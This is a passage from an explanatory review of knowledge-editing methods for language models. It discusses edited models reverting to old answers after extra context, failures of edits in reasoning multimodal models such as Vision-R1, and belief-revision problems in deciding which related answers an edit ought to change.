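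The method predicts how much an answer will change, but not whether it should. It can still help in choosing which facts to protect during an edit or check afterwards, and Baser and colleagues have mapped the predicted interactions among 11,427 facts. Their results also suggest that connections in the belief graphs that look random to a person may follow from similarities inside the model, although nobody has checked this for the fine-tuned RoBERTa models behind those graphs. They did not test Knowledge Neurons, MEND or SLAG.

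### Old answers that come back

An edited model may also give the new answer to a question on its own but return to the old answer when other text comes before the question. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call this superficial editing. In their example, ROME changes the president of the United States from Joe Biden to Donald Trump in LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. The edited model completes "The President of the United States is" with "Donald Trump", but answers "Joe Biden" if the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes first.

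Xie and colleagues tried three kinds of opening text: a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated, and a question like the one about Biden. The last three columns of the table show how often the old answer came back. The reliability and locality figures come from the cases used with Wikipedia summaries.

| Method | Reliability | Locality | After a Wikipedia summary | After repetition | After a question |
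|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 52.4% | 49.5% | 30.7% | 29.1% |
| MEND | 98.3% | 47.6% | 35.2% | 34.5% | 33.7% |
| ROME | 100% | 85.1% | 55.0% | 61.7% | 38.4% |
| MEMIT | 100% | 86.1% | 52.8% | 40.2% | 37.2% |
| PMET | 94.9% | 90.0% | 70.3% | 66.7% | 39.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 100% | 89.0% | 72.5% | 68.2% | 34.5% |

These figures overstate how often ordinary edits fail, because Xie and colleagues built the test set from cases where an edited model had reverted to the old answer. This selection could also favour some editors over others, depending on which editors produced those cases.

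With that caution, the table suggests a trade-off between the two errors. Fine-tuning and MEND disturb unrelated answers the most, but their edits stop working less often than those of the more local methods, especially when the old answer is repeated. PMET and AlphaEdit have the best locality, but their edits are the least stable after a summary or repetition. An edit that applies to very few inputs may stop applying when extra text changes the model's hidden state. The differences between methods are much smaller when the opening text is a question.

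Some of the three kinds of text are fairer tests than others. A Wikipedia summary of a politician may state that he holds the office in question, and users usually want a model to rely on what it has just read. IKE also depends on this behaviour. The opening question is a better test because it mentions the old answer without asserting it.

To find the cause, Xie and colleagues ran an edited model on the plain prompt and replaced its hidden state at one position with the state from a run that included the extra text. Replacing the state at the last token of the subject mattered most in the earlier layers, where the extra text weakened the new answer but did little to strengthen the old one. Replacing the state at the last token of the prompt mattered most in the later layers, where the old answer overtook the new one. Attention in these later layers raised the old answer's probability, while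 the feed-forward layers lowered it.

This fits Niu and colleagues' objection that feed-forward layers are only part of the mechanism. An editor that rewrites only those layers doesn't change attention, which can still bring back the old answer. Xie and colleagues trace the effect to particular attention heads, which they believe encode the original knowledge. However, all three kinds of opening text contain the old answer, so some of these heads may just copy it from the prompt.

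### Edits in models that reason first

In the DeepSeek example from Ren and colleagues, a model wrote the target and then rejected it as it continued reasoning. Multimodal models, which also process images, can fail in a similar way. *CRANE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies three types of failure in edited multimodal models such as Vision-R1, which writes out its reasoning in a marked section before answering.

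The first, structural collapse, is the loss of this format. After fine-tuning, LoRA or WISE, none of Vision-R1's outputs had the required format. With GRACE, 0.5% of outputs had it, and with IKE, which changes no weights, 85.5% did. Some outputs without the format were still readable. After fine-tuning, 27.5% of outputs were garbled or endlessly repetitive, compared with 68% after WISE.

In the second type, cognitive dissonance, the new fact appears in the model's reasoning, but the model rejects it because of the image. In one case, the picture showed the Central Library of the National Autonomous University of Mexico, while the institution was named in the edit as Brasenose College, Oxford. The model recognised the library and rejected the edit. In one test, IKE's success was 10.8% when images contradicted the edit and 57.2% when they did not.

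The third type, shallow internalisation, occurs when an edit works only for the original input. After a GRACE edit, the model gave the new answer for one photograph but the old answer for another photograph of the same subject.

Standard scoring, which uses teacher forcing, missed most of these failures. The six editors tested scored close to 100% because the model never had to write its own reasoning. Huang and colleagues instead count an edit as successful only if the answer is right and the reasoning relies on the new fact. This lowered scores by 5.5 to 99 points on Vision-R1. On LLaVA-1.5, which answers without a separate reasoning stage, scores fell by less than 23 points.

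The paper's own method, CRANE, looks up stored facts and trains the model to follow them even when the image disagrees. It succeeded in 96.9% of conflicting cases, but in its image-based locality test, only 68.1% of answers were unaffected by an irrelevant edit. Following the stored fact is also a debatable goal, because a model that relies on a clear photograph over a false label is reasoning well, even though it fails the test. None of the six editors was Knowledge Neurons, MEND or SLAG.

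### Which answers ought to change

All these tests require knowing which other answers an edit should change. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that which answers should change is often undefined. They treat editing as a case of belief revision, the long-standing philosophical problem of how a rational person should adjust other beliefs after accepting a new one.

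The rule about spouses shows the difficulty. Moteu Ngoli and colleagues use it to argue that if an edit changes the actress Valerie Hobson's citizenship from British to Australian, her husband's nationality should change too. But spouses can have different nationalities, so the right response depends on how strong the other evidence about him is. Suppose that a wife is 30 times as likely to be Australian if her husband is Australian as she is if he is British. If the model initially considers the husband 50 times as likely to be British as Australian, the odds after the edit are

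50 / 30 ≈ 1.7 to 1 that he is British

and its answer should stay the same. If the initial odds are only 10 to 1, they become 1 to 3, and the answer should change. The edit itself, written as (s, r, o → o\*), contains none of this information.

The notation also doesn't distinguish a change in the world from the correction of a mistake. When Boris Johnson replaced Theresa May, a model's answer about the current prime minister had to change, but its answer about the prime minister in 2018 was still right. T5's answer that Mahindra makes the Astra was never true, so an edit should correct it for earlier years too.

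An implication may hold in only one direction. If vipers are vertebrates, they must have brains, but an edit denying that they are vertebrates would not determine whether they have brains, since octopuses and some other invertebrates have them too. Hase and colleagues avoided this problem in 2021 by scoring implied statements only after edits that made the underlying fact true.

The best reply to the objection is that many of the failures are clear errors. Under any reasonable account of belief revision, a correction about the Astra should leave the maker of the F-150 unchanged, and if one person is married to another, the second is also married to the first. MEND failed on questions of both kinds. Tests can focus on such clear cases and supply the missing probabilities for uncertain ones. The 2024 paper supplies them using partly artificial data, then compares an edited model with an ideal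 reasoner that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

This reply works better for testing editing methods than for correcting a real model, because someone making a correction rarely has probabilities for all the neighbouring facts, and many consequences that matter in practice are likely rather than certain. For example, Humphrey could have attended the University of Michigan while living outside Ann Arbor. If such an answer matters, the user has to decide what it should be and check it separately after the edit.
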